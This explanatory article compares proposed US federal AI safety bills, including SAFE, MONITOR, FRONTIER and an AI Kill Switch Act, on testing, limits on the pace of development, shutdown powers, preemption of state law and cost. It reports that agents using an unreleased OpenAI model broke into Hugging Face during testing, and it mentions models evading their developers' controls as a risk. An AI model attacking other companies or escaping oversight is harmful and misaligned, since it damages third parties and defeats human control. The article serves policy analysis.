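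Under SAFE (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations), government employees would test a model before the company used it internally and again before the company released it. The earlier test matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face used a model that OpenAI had not released. MONITOR would require approval only before release, which would have been too late in that case.

The draft also directly addresses the pace of development, which neither of the other bills does. CAISI could require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and to keep a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people.

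A limit of this kind would be hard to write. Suppose CAISI allowed a company to double its training computation every year. After three years its largest training run could be eight times as big. If algorithms also became twice as efficient every year, which was the rate Amodei gave the Senate in 2023, that run would achieve as much as a run 64 times as big would have at the start. CAISI could limit capabilities instead, but then it would need tests that are still hard enough for the next model. The British AI Security Institute has already had trouble keeping its cyber tests hard enough.

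The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would turn the administration's informal approvals into a licensing system. A statute can specify what a company must show to get a licence, and Congress can change those conditions in public. But licensing concentrates a lot of power in one decision, which the regulator would make with help from outside testers who may depend on the industry for work.

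In September, Schiff had backed "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He wrote that Congress had failed to act on social media and foreign interference online and must not fail again.

FRONTIER leaves the most to the companies. In the July version, large developers would write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, report serious incidents and undergo a yearly audit. The largest would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, reports that this requirement applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The verifier would judge whether a company's framework, if followed as written, would keep catastrophic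 risk at an acceptable level. Even without a federal standard, this would be a real improvement on the Illinois audit, which mainly checks whether a company follows its framework.

Obernolte led the July version with Trahan but had not formally joined her revision, so SAFE was the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an incident counts only if it happens outside red teaming or other structured testing, and a system is covered only if its operator offers it to others. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test of an unreleased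 model, so the bill's definitions might exclude the case that prompted it.

### Elections and discrimination in the bills

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists public safety, critical infrastructure and national security as what SAFE is meant to protect. It doesn't mention elections or discrimination, and neither does Transformer's comparison of the three bills. Jacobs also refers to "the systems we all depend on", which could include elections. But if testing for political manipulation were an important part of SAFE, its sponsors would probably have highlighted it, since they released the outline a few weeks after an election full of AI ads.

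FRONTIER targets catastrophic risk. Lawyers cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) say its parent draft appears to borrow from the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. If FRONTIER defines "catastrophic" as those states do, an election deepfake campaign would again fall outside the definition.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft, which clearly leaves out elections. CNA reports that under it the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. In 2023 Amodei told senators that a testing regime could also cover misinformation and bias. His 30 November 2026 outline for legislation,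 described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, focuses on dangerous models and on AI that builds better AI. It includes a possible 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a powerful new model to develop the next one.

SAFE might reach some present harms another way, by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face is an obvious example of such a third party. A candidate shown in a deepfake is a harder case, because the person who made the video intended the result. A job applicant rejected by a biased AI agent might have a claim if nobody meant the agent to discriminate, but the developer would argue that the employer made the decision. Courts would have to settle these questions, which could take years.

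### The cost of compliance

The technology industry's best-known estimate is that the federal government would gain about $600 billion by 2035 if federal law overrode state AI laws. It comes from the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also dates from November 2025, before any of these bills existed, so it doesn't measure what they would cost.

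Tim Wu raised a better objection in 2023 when he argued that complicated rules burden small companies most. The announcement of the July FRONTIER Act from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office contains a good answer on cost: the bill's duties depend on large spending on AI research, so most small companies would be spared.

Even a large company could be stuck if there were too few qualified verifiers. amuse on X compares this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. In case of such a shortage, FRONTIER would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the market for verifiers every year, which would reveal the shortage but not end it. SAFE would avoid licensed firms, but the government would have to persuade enough skilled evaluators to work for a government salary.

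### Free speech and the power to shut a model down

The First Amendment, which defeated California's deepfake law, also binds Congress. A requirement to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons is probably fairly safe from challenge, because it concerns a dangerous ability. A licence that depended on what a model said about a candidate would be much easier to challenge, because American courts are especially suspicious of officials who decide in advance what people may publish. Courts have not yet settled how far the Constitution protects a model's output. The risk of a challenge may be one practical reason to keep political content out of a licensing law.

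Officials can also pressure a company without a formal ban, a practice known as jawboning. The June draft would have ordered a study of jawboning and censorship.

A president could abuse an emergency power more directly. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, who thinks that rulemaking and emergency shutdowns are the easiest powers for a president to misuse against a company he dislikes. Such misuse is plausible, given that the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February.

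The July FRONTIER Act would allow administrative review and limited court review of emergency orders, and would preserve constitutional claims. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a model. That would protect better against abuse but take longer, and a few days could matter if a model were already attacking other companies. Anthropic also has an interest in making shutdowns difficult. However, the events of June suggest that a president who wants to stop a model may not need any of these bills.

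### Federal power over state law

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The July 2026 version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

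Trahan narrowed her proposal on 19 November so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. SAFE and MONITOR would also leave stronger state laws in place, an approach lawyers call a floor.

Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. At a 1 December debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he said some companies might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections. If it did, most states would have less reason to add their own protections.

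Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, proposed instead that the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep responsibility for children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He rejected the earlier three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

States already have laws on most of these subjects, which is an advantage for Fiefia's plan. The plan works less well for election deepfakes, which cross state lines as easily as computer viruses do. The ruling on AB 2655 also suggests that only Congress can make platforms take fakes down, for example through a duty like the one in the Take It Down Act.

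### SAFE's 18-month delay

Apart from the emergency orders, most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. At the pace the British institute estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber task a model can complete would grow about 14-fold in that time. If Congress passed SAFE in June 2027, the main duties would start in December 2028, and the evaluators would be testing models that nobody had seen when the bill was written.

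There are reasons for some delay. CAISI would have to hire evaluators, write standards and arrange secure access to the models. The EU set a date for its high-risk duties before the technical standards were ready and then had to postpone the duties. In the meantime, the government could use its emergency power, and state laws would still apply.

But officials can use an emergency power only if they know about the emergency. Incident reporting and whistleblower protections don't need elaborate technical standards, so Congress could start them within weeks and leave the full testing regime for later.

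Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, thinks none of this goes far enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, which the summary of their bill defines partly as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. A ban would also require a test for superintelligence, which people disagree about even more than tests for persuasion.

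### Laws that start from the harm

Congress could also write laws that target particular harms regardless of which model causes them, as the Take It Down Act does. The act applies to fakes made with a small free program or the latest frontier model, and prosecutors don't have to prove how much computation was used to train the model.

The same approach could cover part of the election problem. A federal law could punish anyone who uses a cloned voice to lie about when or where to vote, which is close to one of the narrow rules Judge Mendez suggested to California. To address discrimination, Congress could require employers to keep records of decisions made with AI and show them to rejected applicants who complain. Neither law would need a compute threshold or a forecast of what models will be able to do in 2030.

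Like Wu's preference for acting on actual harm, laws centred on harm are weak on timing. Prosecution would come too late to stop an engineered virus, and prosecutors may never find an anonymous culprit abroad. Such laws are a poor replacement for SAFE or MONITOR, but they would cover much of what those bills appear to leave out. Congress could pass them separately, without first agreeing on how to test a frontier model.

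### The bills in the next Congress

All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That makes a vote on the bills more likely, but Trump can veto any that pass, and in September he dismissed the AI executives' calls for a slowdown.

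Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists frontier model safety and civil rights as separate priorities for the Democrats. House leaders have not ruled out a special committee that could consider AI as a whole, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to keep their own jurisdictions.
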